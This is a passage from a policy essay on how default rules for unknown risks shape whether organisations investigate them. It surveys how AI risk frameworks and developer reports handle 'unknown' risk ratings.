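A default rule also affects whether organisations investigate unknown risks. Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million, and a $1 million study has a 40% chance of showing that they are necessary. If regulators assume the worst about unknown risks, the company pays $10 million without the study and an average of $5 million with it, so it has a reason to investigate. If regulators allow projects with unknown risks to go ahead, the company pays nothing without the study and an average of $5 million with it, so it is better off not investigating unless it expects to pay for the harm later.

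Even people who want answers may face too many unknowns. *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* reports that 16,355 species, about 15% of those assessed, are Data Deficient, and that conservation managers can't tell whether these species need help. It identifies the places where research is most urgent. Birds are easier to manage because only 37 species are Data Deficient, and BirdLife treats all of them as a high priority. An AI developer with hundreds of unknown risks could start with those for which it can't rule out the worst rating.

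### Unknowns in AI rules and forms

AI rules and forms in use in 2025 and 2026 contain parts of such a system. In its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to document risks they cannot measure, but doesn't specify what they must do next. The EU's code of practice has no "unknown" rating, but it sets a fixed consequence for developers that can't show a risk is acceptable.

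The Australian Capital Territory's draft form has a default rule, which amounts to proceeding with monitoring, but it treats an unanswered question as "midrange risk" instead of "unknown".

Developers have included confidence statements in their own reports, though not consistently. Anthropic attached one to its February 2026 rating for new kinds of weapons, but in August it raised its misalignment rating instead of adding one. OpenAI came closest to an explicit "unknown" in its announcement about Astra. It chose the restrictions specifically for that case, so other developers and regulators can't tell from them what would happen to the next model in the same position.
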